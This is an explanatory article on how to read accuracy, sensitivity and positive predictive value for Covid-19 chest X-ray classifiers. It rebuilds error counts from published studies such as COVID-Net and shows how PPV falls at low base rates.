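# Positive predictive value and false positives in Covid-19 screening classifiers for chest radiographs

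## What the classifiers do and how their errors are counted

A Covid-19 screening classifier for chest radiographs is a program that labels a chest X-ray as Covid-19 or not. Researchers began publishing these classifiers in early 2020. They often built them by retraining general image-recognition networks from the VGG and ResNet families, and many reported accuracy above 90%. Accuracy is the share of all patients whom the classifier labels correctly. To interpret a positive result, a doctor needs the positive predictive value (PPV), which is the share of flagged patients who are infected. The two can differ widely because a classifier can label most patients correctly and still be wrong about most of those it flags.

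### Why chest radiographs

The reference test for infection is RT-PCR (reverse transcription polymerase chain reaction), a laboratory test for viral RNA, usually on a swab from the nose or throat. In the spring of 2020, many hospitals could not get enough of these tests or could not get results quickly. Rubin, Ryerson and colleagues (2020) reported waits of 6 to more than 48 hours, with most sites waiting at least 12, in *The Role of Chest Imaging in Patient Management during the COVID-19 Pandemic*, a consensus statement from the Fleischner Society for chest imaging. A result that arrives the next day is too late for an emergency department that must allocate its last beds that night. RT-PCR also misses some infected patients.

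*COVID-Net* (Wang, Lin and Wong, 2020) introduced one of the first openly available Covid-19 classifiers for chest X-rays. Wang and colleagues pointed out that X-ray machines are standard equipment in most health systems, while CT scanners, which build a three-dimensional image from many X-rays, cost too much for many hospitals in developing countries. Staff can also wheel a portable X-ray unit into an isolation room, so the infectious patient does not have to travel. Wang and colleagues saw the need for expert radiologists as the bottleneck, because the signs can be subtle, and a program might speed up the reading.

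The radiograph itself is less helpful, because Covid-19 pneumonia typically produces hazy patches, often in both lungs, and so do other infections. The American College of Radiology (ACR, 2020) warned in March 2020 that the findings overlap with those of influenza, H1N1, SARS and MERS, when influenza was much more common in the United States than Covid-19. It called for a viral test to confirm the infection even when the image suggested Covid-19.

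A clear radiograph does not rule out Covid-19 either, since early or mild disease often leaves no visible trace. Rubin and colleagues contrasted Wuhan, where patients were encouraged to come in early and chest radiographs had little value, with New York, where officials told people to stay at home until their symptoms were advanced and radiographs were often abnormal on arrival. The disease and the machines were the same in both cities, but the usefulness of the radiographs depended on how sick patients were when they came in.

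*How accurate is chest imaging for diagnosing COVID-19?*, a 2022 Cochrane review, combined 17 studies of chest X-ray covering 8,529 people with suspected Covid-19. On average, X-ray correctly identified 73% of infected people and wrongly identified 27% of uninfected people as infected. These averages are rough, because the share of infected people found ranged from 44% to 94% across studies, and about half of all the imaging studies in the review had a high or unclear risk of bias. Still, a program that reports correctly classifying 95% of infected people and 95% of uninfected people would beat both averages by more than 20 percentage points, which is a reason to examine its test data closely.

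### From image to score to label

VGG and ResNet are convolutional neural networks. Yamashita, Nishio and colleagues (2018), in *Convolutional neural networks*, explain to radiologists how these networks work. A computer stores a radiograph as a grid of numbers, one brightness value per pixel. The network places a much smaller grid of weights, typically 3 by 3, over one corner of the image, multiplies each weight by the pixel under it, and adds up the products. It writes the sum into a new grid, moves one pixel along and repeats. Each set of weights produces its own grid, called a feature map. One set gives high sums at vertical edges, another at horizontal edges. The network then replaces negative sums with zero.

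Each later layer does the same to the feature maps from the layer before it. Between some layers, a pooling step keeps only the largest value in each 2-by-2 patch, which halves the map's height and width. Later layers therefore draw on larger regions of the lung. One or more fully connected layers then combine all the features, and a final function turns the result into a score between 0 and 1 for each class.

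During training, an algorithm compares the network's scores with the known labels and repeatedly adjusts every weight in the direction that reduces the error. Researchers keep some images out of training. They use a validation set to choose between versions of the network and a test set, ideally only once, to measure the final version. This procedure does not restrict the network to signs of disease. If the lettering on a film happens to predict the label in the training data, training will adjust the weights to respond to the lettering. A feature that predicts the label without being a sign of the disease is called a shortcut.

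VGG is the plainer design. Simonyan and Zisserman (2014), in *Very Deep Convolutional Networks for Large-Scale Image Recognition*, stacked 3-by-3 layers to build networks with 16 or 19 layers with weights. Three 3-by-3 layers in a row cover the same area of the image as one 7-by-7 layer, but they use 45% fewer weights and can combine features in more complex ways.

Stacking stops working at some point. He, Zhang and colleagues (2015), in *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition*, found that a plain network of 34 layers misclassified 28.5% of the validation images in a standard benchmark, while one of 18 layers misclassified 27.9%. The deeper network did worse on its own training images too, so it had not simply memorised them. It was harder to train. Their remedy, ResNet, adds skip connections, which carry the input *x* of a small block of layers around the block and add it to the block's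 output:

*y* = *F*(*x*) + *x*

The layers in the block now have to learn only the correction *F*(*x*). If no correction is needed, training can push their weights towards zero so that the block passes its input on unchanged. Skip connections reduced the 34-layer network's error to 25.0%. He and colleagues call them "shortcut connections", but they are unrelated to the shortcuts described above. ResNet-50, a common choice for Covid-19 work, has 50 layers.

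The benchmark was ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs; the version used in both papers has about 1.3 million training images in 1,000 classes. Pretraining on ImageNet means training the network on those photographs first, then replacing its last layer with one for the new labels and continuing training on radiographs. Pretraining is used because Covid-19 radiographs are scarce. The dataset that Wang and colleagues assembled held 13,975 chest radiographs, of which 358, from 266 patients, showed Covid-19. A few hundred images are far too few to train millions of weights from scratch, but weights that already detect edges and textures need only adjustment.

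Wang and colleagues' network, COVID-Net, classifies each radiograph as showing no infection, Covid-19, or another infection. On their test set it reached an accuracy of 93.3%, compared with 90.6% for ResNet-50 and 83.0% for VGG-19.

The classifier calls a radiograph positive if its score is above a set threshold. A radiograph that scores 0.62 is positive with a threshold of 0.5 but negative with a threshold of 0.7. Raising the threshold leads to fewer false positives but more missed infections. Networks with three classes often use no threshold and choose the class with the highest score. The score comes from a function fitted to training data, in which Covid-19 may have been far more common than it is among the hospital's patients. A score of 0.62 therefore does not mean that the patient has a 62% chance of infection.

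### The four outcomes and the measures built on them

The reference test labels each patient as infected or not, and the classifier either flags the patient or does not, so there are four possible outcomes. As an invented example, suppose a hospital runs a classifier on 1,000 patients, 100 of whom are infected.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infected | 80 true positives | 20 false negatives | 100 |
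| Uninfected | 45 false positives | 855 true negatives | 900 |
| Total | 125 | 875 | 1,000 |

Every measure in common use comes from these cells.

| Measure | Definition | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity (recall) | Share of infected patients whom the classifier flags | 80 / 100 | 80% |
| Specificity | Share of uninfected patients whom the classifier does not flag | 855 / 900 | 95% |
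| False-positive rate | Share of uninfected patients whom the classifier flags; one minus specificity | 45 / 900 | 5% |
| Positive predictive value (PPV, precision) | Share of flagged patients who are infected | 80 / 125 | 64% |
| Negative predictive value (NPV) | Share of unflagged patients who are not infected | 855 / 875 | 97.7% |
| Accuracy | Share of all patients classified correctly | (80 + 855) / 1,000 | 93.5% |
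| Prevalence (base rate) | Share of the tested group that is infected | 100 / 1,000 | 10% |
| Positive likelihood ratio | Sensitivity divided by the false-positive rate | 80% / 5% | 16 |

Sensitivity and specificity are shares of a row. To compute sensitivity one looks only at the infected patients, and to compute specificity only at the uninfected. PPV is a share of a column: it takes everyone in the "Flagged" column, from both rows, and asks how many belong there. This is why the 45 false positives leave sensitivity untouched and yet drag PPV down to 64%. (Some publications put infection status in the columns instead, and then the shares swap places.)

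People often confuse sensitivity with PPV. Trevethan (2017), in *Sensitivity, Specificity, and Predictive Values*, traces the mistake to a familiar error in logic, like concluding that a four-legged animal is usually a dog because dogs usually have four legs. Similarly, although 80% of the infected patients in the table test positive, it does not follow that 80% of positive results come from infected patients. Trevethan recommends using sensitivity and specificity to judge the test, and predictive values to judge what a result means for the person who received it.

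Multiplying the odds of infection before the test by the likelihood ratio gives the odds after a positive result. In the example, the odds before the test are 100 to 900, or 1 to 9. The likelihood ratio is 16, so the odds after a positive result are 16 to 9. That is a probability of 16 out of 25, or 64%, the same PPV as before.

Accuracy combines both rows, so it depends mostly on the larger one. A program that called all 1,000 patients uninfected would be right 900 times, giving it an accuracy of 90% even though it missed all 100 infected patients.

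### Screening, triage and diagnosis

Strictly, screening means testing people who have no symptoms, or no particular reason to suspect the disease. Triage sorts people who are already ill, to decide who needs a bed, an isolation room or the next available laboratory test. Diagnosis determines whether a patient has the disease. Papers on Covid-19 classifiers use "screening" loosely for all three. Wang and colleagues, for instance, call their network a screening tool, but one use they give for it is helping clinicians decide whom to send for RT-PCR first, which is triage.

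The professional bodies treated screening, triage and diagnosis differently. Rubin and colleagues advised against routine imaging to screen people without symptoms. They supported it for triage where resources were short, infection was common and the patient had moderate to severe symptoms. In those conditions they also accepted strongly suggestive images as a presumptive diagnosis, and acknowledged that this departed from other published recommendations. Circumstances partly explain their disagreement with the ACR, which insisted on viral confirmation. Several members of Rubin's Fleischner panel had worked in Wuhan, northern Italy or New York at the height of the outbreaks, when a patient there with pneumonia very probably had Covid-19.

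The base rate of infection was 62% in the X-ray studies that Cochrane pooled, all of which were in people with suspected Covid-19. It was 10% in Cochrane's ten studies of people without symptoms. Only one of those ten used X-ray, so there was very little direct evidence on using X-rays to screen people without symptoms.

### False-positive bias

False-positive bias is a classifier's systematic tendency to flag uninfected patients. A large bias can go unnoticed because accuracy, and even PPV, may look acceptable if the test set contains few uninfected patients.

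When most patients are infected, readers can have a high PPV even if they flag many of the uninfected. In *Diagnostic performance of chest radiography in high COVID-19 prevalence setting*, two residents in consensus read the radiographs of 680 emergency patients from February and March 2020, of whom 547, or 80%, had tested positive. The residents flagged 42% of the uninfected patients, but their PPV was still 88.0% because only 133 patients were uninfected. An expert radiologist reading the same images flagged 19% of the uninfected, less than half the residents' rate, but had a PPV of 94.5%, only 6.5 percentage points higher.

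A hospital may see too many false alarms because of the classifier or because of the base rate. If the false-positive rate of the classifier in the table rose from 5% to 30% and nothing else changed, it would flag 270 uninfected patients alongside the 80 infected ones, and PPV would drop to 23%. This is false-positive bias in the strict sense. If the rate stayed at 5% but only 20 of the 1,000 patients were infected, the same classifier would flag 16 of them and 49 of the 980 uninfected, for a PPV of 25%. PPV is low in this case because nearly everyone tested is uninfected, so even a small false-positive rate produces many false alarms.

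A hospital could hardly tell from the PPV alone whether a low value comes from a high false-positive rate or a low base rate, though the two call for different responses. Running the classifier on patients known to be uninfected reveals a high false-positive rate, which better training data may reduce. A low base rate is a property of the people tested. It often comes as a surprise because of prevalence shift, a difference in base rate between the data used for development and the place of use. For example, a classifier may be built and tested on a collection with many Covid-19 cases, then used in a clinic where the disease is rare.

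## Rebuilding the error counts behind a reported accuracy

Unlike accuracy, the four error counts show whether a low PPV comes from the classifier or from the base rate. *Testing the Consistency of Performance Scores Reported for Binary Classification Problems* (Fazekas and Kovács, 2023) observes that researchers rarely print those counts and usually condense them into a few percentages. A reader can often recover the counts from the percentages, because each count is a whole number and few whole numbers match the reported figures.

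### Working back from three percentages

Hall, Paul and colleagues (2020), in *Finding COVID-19 from Chest X-rays using Deep Learning on a Small Dataset*, averaged the outputs of three kinds of network: ResNet50, VGG16 and a small network of their own. They tested the combination on 33 radiographs of Covid-19 and 218 of other pneumonia, none of which were used in training. They reported an accuracy of 91.24%, a sensitivity of 0.7879 and a false-positive rate of 6.88%.

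The networks had a sensitivity of 0.7879 on the 33 Covid-19 images, so they found 26 and missed 7 (0.7879 × 33 = 26.0). Their false-positive rate on the 218 other images was 0.0688, so they flagged 15 and cleared 203 (0.0688 × 218 = 15.0).

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covid-19 | 26 | 7 | 33 |
| Other pneumonia | 15 | 203 | 218 |
| Total | 41 | 210 | 251 |

The reported accuracy was not used in this calculation, so it can serve as a check. The networks labelled 26 + 203 = 229 of 251 images correctly, or 91.24%, which matches the reported figure.

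Hall and colleagues did not report a PPV, but from the table it works out to 26 of 41 flagged images, or 63%. The other 15 (37%) showed a different type of pneumonia. These errors lower accuracy by only 6 percentage points because accuracy is calculated over all 251 images.

A program that called every image in the table negative would classify all 218 pneumonia images correctly, for an accuracy of 86.9%. The networks classified 11 more images correctly than this baseline, because they identified 26 Covid-19 images but raised 15 false alarms. The rarer the disease, the harder this baseline is to beat. *Performance metrics in machine learning* (Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer, 2026) gives a hypothetical example with 100 infected people among 10,000. A model that finds 80 of the 100 and correctly clears 95% of the rest has an accuracy of 94.9%, while one that always answers "negative" has an accuracy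 of 99.0%.

Rebuilding the counts also settles a contradiction in the paper. The abstract gives 218 pneumonia images, but the main text gives 208, for a total of 241. With 208 images, no whole number of correct results gives the printed specificity of 93.12%, since 193 correct would be 92.79% and 194 would be 93.27%. The figure of 218 fits, and it also equals the 320 pneumonia images that Hall and colleagues had collected minus the 102 used for training.

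In another experiment, Hall and colleagues tested ResNet50 alone on 102 Covid-19 and 102 pneumonia images. They used ten-fold cross-validation, which splits the images into ten parts (folds) and tests on each after training on the other nine. The network correctly flagged 82 Covid-19 images and wrongly flagged one pneumonia image, for a PPV of 82 out of 83, or 98.8%. These counts give an accuracy of 89.7%. The paper reports 89.2%, which corresponds to one fewer correct image, perhaps because of a slip or averaging over the folds. Accuracy was lower than the combined networks' 91.24%, but PPV was higher, partly because the base rate was 50% here and 13% in the other test. The false-positive rate was also lower, at 1% against 7%.

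The number of false positives means little without the number of uninfected patients. Hall and colleagues quote the counts from a VGG19 study by Apostolopoulos and Mpesiana, which also had 15 false positives. That study had 1,204 images without Covid-19 and 208 true positives, so its false-positive rate was 1.2% and its PPV was 93%.

### Testing whether any counts fit

Fazekas and Kovács turned this kind of arithmetic into a formal test and released it as a software package, mlscorecheck. The user enters the numbers of infected and uninfected cases and the reported scores. In its simplest form, the test tries every possible pair of true-positive and true-negative counts and keeps those that reproduce all the scores within rounding. If no pair fits, it is mathematically certain that either the scores or the description of the test set is wrong.

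They applied the test to ten highly cited papers on classifying skin lesions. Seven gave enough detail. Two of the seven passed, three had a few misfits that could be typing errors, and two had scores that did not fit the test as described. In one of those two, the accuracy was higher than both the sensitivity and the specificity. That cannot happen, because accuracy is a weighted average of the two:

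accuracy = prevalence × sensitivity + (1 − prevalence) × specificity

A reader can rearrange this to recover a prevalence that a paper leaves out:

prevalence = (accuracy − specificity) / (sensitivity − specificity)

For the combined networks of Hall and colleagues, the formula gives a prevalence of 13.1%, which agrees with 33 out of 251. The formula is unreliable when sensitivity and specificity are close together. Baygin and colleagues found that with an accuracy of 0.90, a sensitivity of 0.91 and a specificity of 0.90, rounding alone leaves every prevalence from 0 to 100% possible. More decimals narrow the possibilities. In their example of a test set with 100 positive and 900 negative cases, nine pairs of counts fit an accuracy of 0.89, a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.90, but only one pair fits if the same scores are given to four decimals.

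Cross-validation can cause a consistency check to reject genuine scores. Researchers often compute each score separately in every fold and report the average, which generally differs slightly from the score computed from the total counts. In a five-fold example by Baygin and colleagues, mlscorecheck rejected genuine scores when they were treated as coming from a single test set, but accepted them when they were treated as averages. Baygin and colleagues recommend classing a cross-validated report as "not assessable" unless the checker knows how the folds were combined.

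Reported scores that no possible error counts could produce can reveal a flaw in the experiment. Fazekas and Kovács examined a study that predicted premature birth from electrical recordings of the uterus, with 38 positive and 262 negative recordings. The study's scores, all above 91%, were impossible under any of the 918 ways of dividing those recordings into five folds. They were consistent with a test set containing 244 positives, most of them synthetic recordings that an algorithm had made from the original 38. The test data probably included near-copies of the training data, which made the task much too easy.

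### One false positive in 200

The percentages in the COVID-Net paper are consistent with a test set of 100 images in each of three classes. For example, COVID-Net's sensitivities of 95%, 94% and 91% would then mean 280 correctly classified images out of 300, an accuracy of 93.3%.

The Covid-19 counts can be rebuilt by treating the other two classes together as 200 negatives. COVID-Net correctly identified 91 Covid-19 images and had a PPV of 98.9%, which is 91 out of 92, so it produced one false positive. Wang and colleagues confirm this in their text and report that the image came from a patient with another infection. The same steps work for the two networks they compared with COVID-Net.

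| Network | Accuracy | All errors | Missed Covid-19 images | Errors on the 200 other images | Of these, flagged as Covid-19 | PPV for Covid-19 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-19 | 83.0% | 51 | 39 | 12 | 1 | 61/62 = 98.4% |
| ResNet-50 | 90.6% | 28 | 17 | 11 | 1 | 83/84 = 98.8% |
| COVID-Net | 93.3% | 20 | 9 | 11 | 1 | 91/92 = 98.9% |

The networks differ in accuracy almost entirely because some missed more Covid-19 cases than others. On the 200 other images, they made nearly the same number of errors, mostly by confusing normal lungs with other infections, and each produced one false alarm for Covid-19. These results give a hospital a strong reason to prefer the network with 93.3% accuracy to the one with 83.0% if it is worried about missed cases, but no reason if it is worried about false alarms.

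Wang and colleagues give VGG-19 a sensitivity of 58.7% for Covid-19, but no whole number of correct images out of 100 produces that figure. The accuracy and the PPV both point to 61 correct images. Adding the 98 normal images and 90 images of other infections that VGG-19 classified correctly gives 249 out of 300, which matches the accuracy of 83.0%, and 61 out of 62 matches the PPV of 98.4%. The PPVs for the other two classes imply that VGG-19 called 118 images normal and 120 another infection, which also leaves 62 for Covid-19. Wang and colleagues used the 58.7% figure when they wrote that COVID-Net's sensitivity was more than 32% higher than VGG-19's, but with 61% the gap is 30 percentage points.

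The figure that doesn't fit may be left over from a different test set. *DeepCOVIDExplainer* (Karim, Decker and colleagues, 2020) describes a COVID-Net test set with 92 Covid-19 images, and 54 out of 92 is 58.7%.

One false positive in 200 is a rate of 0.5%, but a single event is too few to estimate the true rate precisely. The Clopper–Pearson interval, the exact method for such counts, gives a 95% interval of about 0.01% to 2.8%. The upper limit is the highest rate at which one or no false positives in 200 would occur 2.5% of the time, and the lower limit is the lowest rate at which one or more would occur 2.5% of the time. Among 1,000 uninfected patients, the interval corresponds to between zero and 28 false positives.

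For 1 in 200, the usual textbook formula, which adds and subtracts 1.96 standard errors, would give −0.5% to 1.5%. A rate cannot be negative, and the upper limit is too optimistic. Baygin and colleagues use either Clopper–Pearson or the Wilson interval, a simpler formula that also stays between 0 and 100%. The Wilson interval here is 0.1% to 2.8%.

These intervals account only for random variation in sampling similar images. The rate may be quite different for radiographs from other sources, and the PPV would fall in a clinic where fewer than a third of patients had Covid-19.

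Some of the earliest tests were far smaller. *COVIDX-Net* (Hemdan, Shouman and Karar, 2020) tested seven networks on ten radiographs, five normal and five of Covid-19. VGG19 was 90% accurate. Its one error was a false positive among the five normal images, so the confidence interval for its false-positive rate runs from 0.5% to 72%. InceptionV3 was 50% accurate because it called all ten images normal. MobileNetV2 had a perfect PPV because the only image it flagged was a Covid-19 case, but it missed the other four cases.

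Even a large test set gives imprecise results for Covid-19 if it contains few cases of the disease. Farooq and Hafeez (2020), in *COVID-ResNet*, tested a ResNet-50 on 637 images from an early version of the COVID-Net data. It made 24 errors, for an accuracy of 96.23%, and its sensitivity and PPV for Covid-19 were both 100%. All 24 errors were therefore confusions among the other three classes (normal, bacterial pneumonia and other viral pneumonia), and the accuracy mostly measured how well the network told those apart. The printed percentages fit a test set with 8 Covid-19 images, and finding 8 out of 8 is compatible with a true sensitivity as low as 63%. Farooq and Hafeez emphasised how few Covid-19 cases they had.

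### A sensitivity labelled as PPV

Rebuilding the counts can also show that a figure has the wrong name. Karim and colleagues combined several networks and reported a PPV of 96.12% for Covid-19. They report that the test set had 129 Covid-19 images, of which the networks labelled three as pneumonia and two as normal. The networks therefore labelled 124 of the 129 correctly, which is 96.12%. This is the sensitivity, because it divides by all the Covid-19 images rather than by all the images labelled Covid-19.

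All 129 of those patients were infected, so this figure is sensitivity. It would have been the same if the networks had flagged every uninfected patient. Karim and colleagues even introduce it as the share of infected people whom the method would diagnose. Conversely, they discuss recall in terms of people who test positive without having the disease.

This mix-up makes their comparison with COVID-Net invalid. They compare their 96.12% with COVID-Net's 98.9%, which is an actual PPV, and call the result acceptable. They should have compared it with COVID-Net's sensitivity, which is 91%.

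The paper's results by class include the PPV under its other name, precision. It was 90.4% on a balanced dataset and 87.7% on an imbalanced one. About one in ten positive results was wrong in the balanced data and one in eight in the imbalanced data, whereas a PPV of 96.12% would mean one in 26. The abstract also lists PPV and precision as separate measures with different values, which is a warning sign because they are the same measure.

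A second inconsistency is that the class results give a sensitivity of about 90% for Covid-19, whereas 124 out of 129 is 96%. Karim and colleagues used five-fold cross-validation, so averaging may explain the difference, but the published figures are not enough to confirm this.

### An accuracy below the always-negative baseline

Errors of this kind continued after the rush of 2020. In *Epanechnikov nonparametric kernel density estimation based feature-learning*, Marsico, Quintero-Rincón and Batatia (2025) tested a much simpler method than a neural network. They used kernel density estimation to fit a smooth curve to the distribution of pixel brightness in each radiograph, then used only the curve's mean and standard deviation to predict Covid-19. They were not trying to compete with neural networks, and they described the performance as moderate.

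To their credit, they published all four counts for the test set.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covid-19 | 665 | 457 | 1,122 |
| Normal | 780 | 2,241 | 3,021 |
| Total | 1,445 | 2,698 | 4,143 |

The classifier labelled 2,906 images correctly, an accuracy of 70.1%. Always answering "normal" would have been right for 3,021 images in the test set, or 72.9%. (The full dataset was 73.8% normal.) The PPV was 46.0%, so most of the flagged patients were healthy. The classifier flagged 780 of the 3,021 healthy people, about one in four. This corresponds to a specificity of 74.18%, which Marsico and colleagues took as a sign of a strong ability to recognise normal patients.

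The classifier still has some value despite losing to the baseline, since it found 665 infected patients whom the baseline would miss. Balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, gives both groups equal weight. The classifier scores 66.7% on this measure, compared with 50% for the baseline. The two numbers therefore carry a little information about the disease. The classifier's positive likelihood ratio is 2.3, compared with 11 for the combined networks of Hall and colleagues.

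The counts also show an error in the F1 score, the harmonic mean of PPV and sensitivity. Marsico and colleagues give 64.24%, but the counts give 51.8%. Using accuracy in place of PPV in the formula produces the printed value, which is 12 percentage points too high because accuracy was much higher than PPV. The same substitution reproduces their F1 score for the training data, 64.17%, so the cause is probably a mistake in the formula rather than a typing error.

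### The procedure

1. Find the numbers of infected and uninfected patients in the test set, not in the whole dataset. If the paper has several classes, put all those without Covid-19 together. If it gives only the total, estimate the prevalence from accuracy, sensitivity and specificity.
2. Multiply the sensitivity by the number infected to get the true positives, and the false-positive rate by the number uninfected to get the false positives. Both results should be very close to whole numbers. If the paper gives PPV but no false-positive rate, divide the true positives by the PPV to get the number flagged, then subtract the true positives.
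3. Recompute the accuracy and every other printed score from the counts. If one does not fit, try any other totals in the paper and check whether the scores are averages over folds before concluding that there is an error.
4. Divide the true positives by everyone flagged. Compare this PPV with any figure that the paper labels PPV or precision.
5. Divide the number uninfected by the total. This is the accuracy of always answering "negative".
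6. Calculate a 95% interval for the false-positive rate, especially if there are only a few false positives or none.
7. Keep the sensitivity and the false-positive rate for use at other base rates. The PPV from step 4 holds only for the mix of patients in the test set.

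## Working out the predictive value at the real base rate

To calculate the PPV for its own patients, a hospital needs the classifier's sensitivity, its false-positive rate and the share of those patients who are infected. Where infection is rare, this PPV is much lower than the published one.

### The formula

Suppose a clinic runs the combined networks of Hall and colleagues on 10,000 patients, 5% of whom are infected. If their sensitivity of 78.79% and false-positive rate of 6.88% hold there, the counts are as follows:

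- Of the 500 infected patients, the networks flag 500 × 0.7879 = 394.
- Of the 9,500 uninfected patients, they flag 9,500 × 0.0688 = 654.
- They flag 394 + 654 = 1,048 patients in all, so the PPV is 394 / 1,048, or 37.6%.

On the test set, where the base rate was 13%, the PPV was 63%.

The total of 10,000 appears in every count, so it cancels out, which leaves a formula in rates alone:

PPV = (sensitivity × prevalence) / (sensitivity × prevalence + false-positive rate × (1 − prevalence))

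The top line is the share of all patients who are infected and flagged. The bottom line adds those who are uninfected and flagged.

Bayes' theorem gives the same result. Write P(infected | positive) for the probability that a patient is infected given a positive result. The probability that a patient is both infected and positive can be worked out in two ways, starting from either fact:

P(positive) × P(infected | positive) = P(infected) × P(positive | infected)

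Dividing both sides by P(positive) gives the theorem:

P(infected | positive) = P(positive | infected) × P(infected) / P(positive)

Here P(positive | infected) is the sensitivity and P(infected) is the prevalence. A positive result comes from either an infected or an uninfected patient, so P(positive) is the sum in the denominator.

A high PPV may be largely due to high prevalence in the group tested. Marateb, Ziaie Nezhad and colleagues (2021), in *Automatic Classification Between COVID-19 and Non-COVID-19 Pneumonia*, used symptoms, blood tests and existing illnesses instead of images. Their classifier had a PPV of 99% in a group where 634 of 752 patients (84%) had Covid-19. With the same sensitivity (96%) and specificity (95%), its PPV would be 50% at a base rate of 5%.

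Wang and colleagues required the software that searched for COVID-Net's architecture to find a network with a sensitivity and a PPV of at least 80% for Covid-19. If a third of the test images show Covid-19, as in their test set, a network with 80% sensitivity can meet both targets while flagging 10% of uninfected patients. Its PPV would then be 30% at a base rate of 5%. A target for the false-positive rate would not have depended on the share of test images showing Covid-19.

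### The odds form and the break-even prevalence

Bayes' theorem can also be written for the uninfected patients. Dividing the first version by the second removes P(positive) and gives the rule for updating odds:

odds after a positive result = odds before the test × positive likelihood ratio

Hall and colleagues' networks have a likelihood ratio of 0.7879 / 0.0688 = 11.45. A base rate of 5% means odds of 1 to 19. Multiplying these by the likelihood ratio gives odds of 0.603, which is a probability of 0.603 / 1.603, or 37.6%, as before.

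This form can also be used to find the likelihood ratio a classifier needs to reach a given PPV. For half of all positive results to be right, the likelihood ratio must equal the odds against infection, which are 19 at a base rate of 5% and 99 at 1%. For 90% to be right, it must be nine times as high, which is 171 at a base rate of 5% and 891 at 1%. A classifier with a sensitivity of 91% reaches 891 only if it flags about one in 1,000 uninfected patients. A test set with 200 uninfected images is far too small to establish such a low rate, because even with no false positives, the upper limit of the 95% interval for the false positive rate would be 1.8%.

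The prevalence at which half of all positives are false is the one at which the two terms on the bottom line of the PPV formula are equal:

break-even prevalence = false-positive rate / (false-positive rate + sensitivity)

The break-even prevalence for Hall and colleagues' classifier is 0.0688 / 0.8567, or 8.0%. In any group with a lower prevalence, most of the patients it flags are uninfected. When sensitivity and specificity are equal, the break-even prevalence equals the false-positive rate, so a classifier that is right about 95% of infected people and 95% of uninfected people breaks even at 5%.

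### PPV at base rates from 1% to 50%

COVID-Net and the networks of Hall and colleagues are single classifiers with small test sets. In *Application of Artificial Intelligence for Screening COVID-19 Patients Using Digital Images*, Poly, Islam and colleagues (2021) pooled 16 studies of deep-learning classifiers from the first four months of 2020, half on X-rays and half on CT. The pooled sensitivity was 95% and specificity was 96%.

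For comparison, *Diagnostic Performance of CT and Reverse Transcriptase-Polymerase Chain Reaction for Coronavirus Disease*, a 2020 meta-analysis in *Radiology*, found that human readers of chest CT had a sensitivity of 94% and a specificity of 37%.

The table applies the formula to all of these. COVID-Net appears twice because its false-positive rate of 0.5% comes from a single false positive among 200 images. Its second row uses the upper limit of the 95% interval, which is 2.75% before rounding.

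| Test | Sensitivity | False-positive rate | Break-even prevalence | PPV at 1% | PPV at 5% | PPV at 10% | PPV at 33% | PPV at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-Net | 91% | 0.5% | 0.5% | 64.8% | 90.5% | 95.3% | 98.9% | 99.5% |
| COVID-Net, upper limit | 91% | 2.75% | 2.9% | 25.1% | 63.5% | 78.6% | 94.2% | 97.1% |
| Poly and colleagues, pooled | 95% | 4% | 4.0% | 19.3% | 55.6% | 72.5% | 92.1% | 96.0% |
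| Hall and colleagues | 78.79% | 6.88% | 8.0% | 10.4% | 37.6% | 56.0% | 84.9% | 92.0% |
| Chest CT | 94% | 63% | 40.1% | 1.5% | 7.3% | 14.2% | 42.4% | 59.9% |

The PPVs of the X-ray classifiers and the pooled result are all above 90% at a base rate of 50%, but they range from 10% to 65% at a base rate of 1%. A balanced test set therefore makes it easy to miss the differences in false-positive rate that matter most in screening.

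The PPVs in the two COVID-Net rows are close at a base rate of 33% but far apart at 1%. If the true false positive rate were at the lower limit of the interval, the PPV at a 1% base rate would be about 99%. One false positive in 200 images is therefore compatible with anything from about a quarter of the tool's positive results being correct to nearly all of them.

The pooled row is also uncertain. Poly and colleagues pooled the studies' likelihood ratios directly and got 19.02 (95% interval 12.83 to 28.19). Dividing the pooled sensitivity by the pooled false-positive rate gives a different figure, 23.75, because a ratio of averages generally differs from an average of ratios. At a base rate of 5%, a likelihood ratio of 19.02 gives a PPV of 50%, with a 95% interval of 40% to 60%.

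The X-ray studies on their own did slightly better, with a sensitivity of 96% and a specificity of 97%, which gives a PPV of 63% at a base rate of 5%. Excluding one study with perfect scores and one with no listed sensitivity, the individual studies' published rates would give PPVs from 52% to 90% at that base rate.

The inputs may also be unreliable. Poly and colleagues rated all 16 studies at high risk of bias in the reference test. Three of the accuracies they list are impossible because they fall outside the range between the study's sensitivity and specificity. Two of these are for studies by Apostolopoulos and co-workers and seem to have been swapped. The listed image counts imply accuracies of 96.8% for the first study and 99.2% for the second, but the listed accuracies are 99.18% and 96.78%. This error does not affect the PPVs, which at a given base rate depend only on sensitivity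 and specificity.

### Chest CT in the spring of 2020

Some researchers had proposed CT as a primary screening test in epidemic areas. Its specificity was 37%, so it flagged 63% of uninfected patients, and a positive scan multiplied the odds of infection by only 1.5 (the likelihood ratio). The clinical guideline *Chemoprophylaxis, diagnosis, treatments, and discharge management of COVID-19* (Jin, Zhan and colleagues, 2020) reported that the PPV of CT was 1.5% at a prevalence of 1%, 14.2% at 10%, and 48.8% at 39%, the pooled prevalence in China.

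They advised against using CT or X-ray as the main screening or diagnostic method where prevalence is low. Yet they strongly recommended isolating suspected patients with typical images and treating them as Covid-19 cases, because the virus was spreading rapidly and a diagnosis was urgently needed. They made this recommendation even though they rated the evidence as very low quality. The two recommendations are compatible because, before any imaging, a suspected patient in the middle of an outbreak is much more likely to be infected than someone screened where prevalence is low.

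The NPV of CT is high by comparison, at 99.8% for a prevalence of 1%, but a negative result adds less than one percentage point because 99% of those patients are uninfected to begin with. It adds more at a prevalence of 10%, where the chance of being uninfected rises from 90% to 98.2%. Ebrahimzadeh, Islam and colleagues likewise concluded in the 2022 edition of the Cochrane review, *Thoracic imaging tests for the diagnosis of COVID-19*, that CT may be more useful for ruling out Covid-19 than for telling it apart from other respiratory illness.

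PPV rises and NPV falls as infection becomes more common. *Radiological Society of North America Expert Consensus Document on Reporting Chest CT* gives a PPV of 92% and an NPV of 42% for a population with a prevalence of 85%. A doctor who assumed that every patient in that population had Covid-19 would already be right 85% of the time, so the 92% is less impressive than it looks next to 1.5%.

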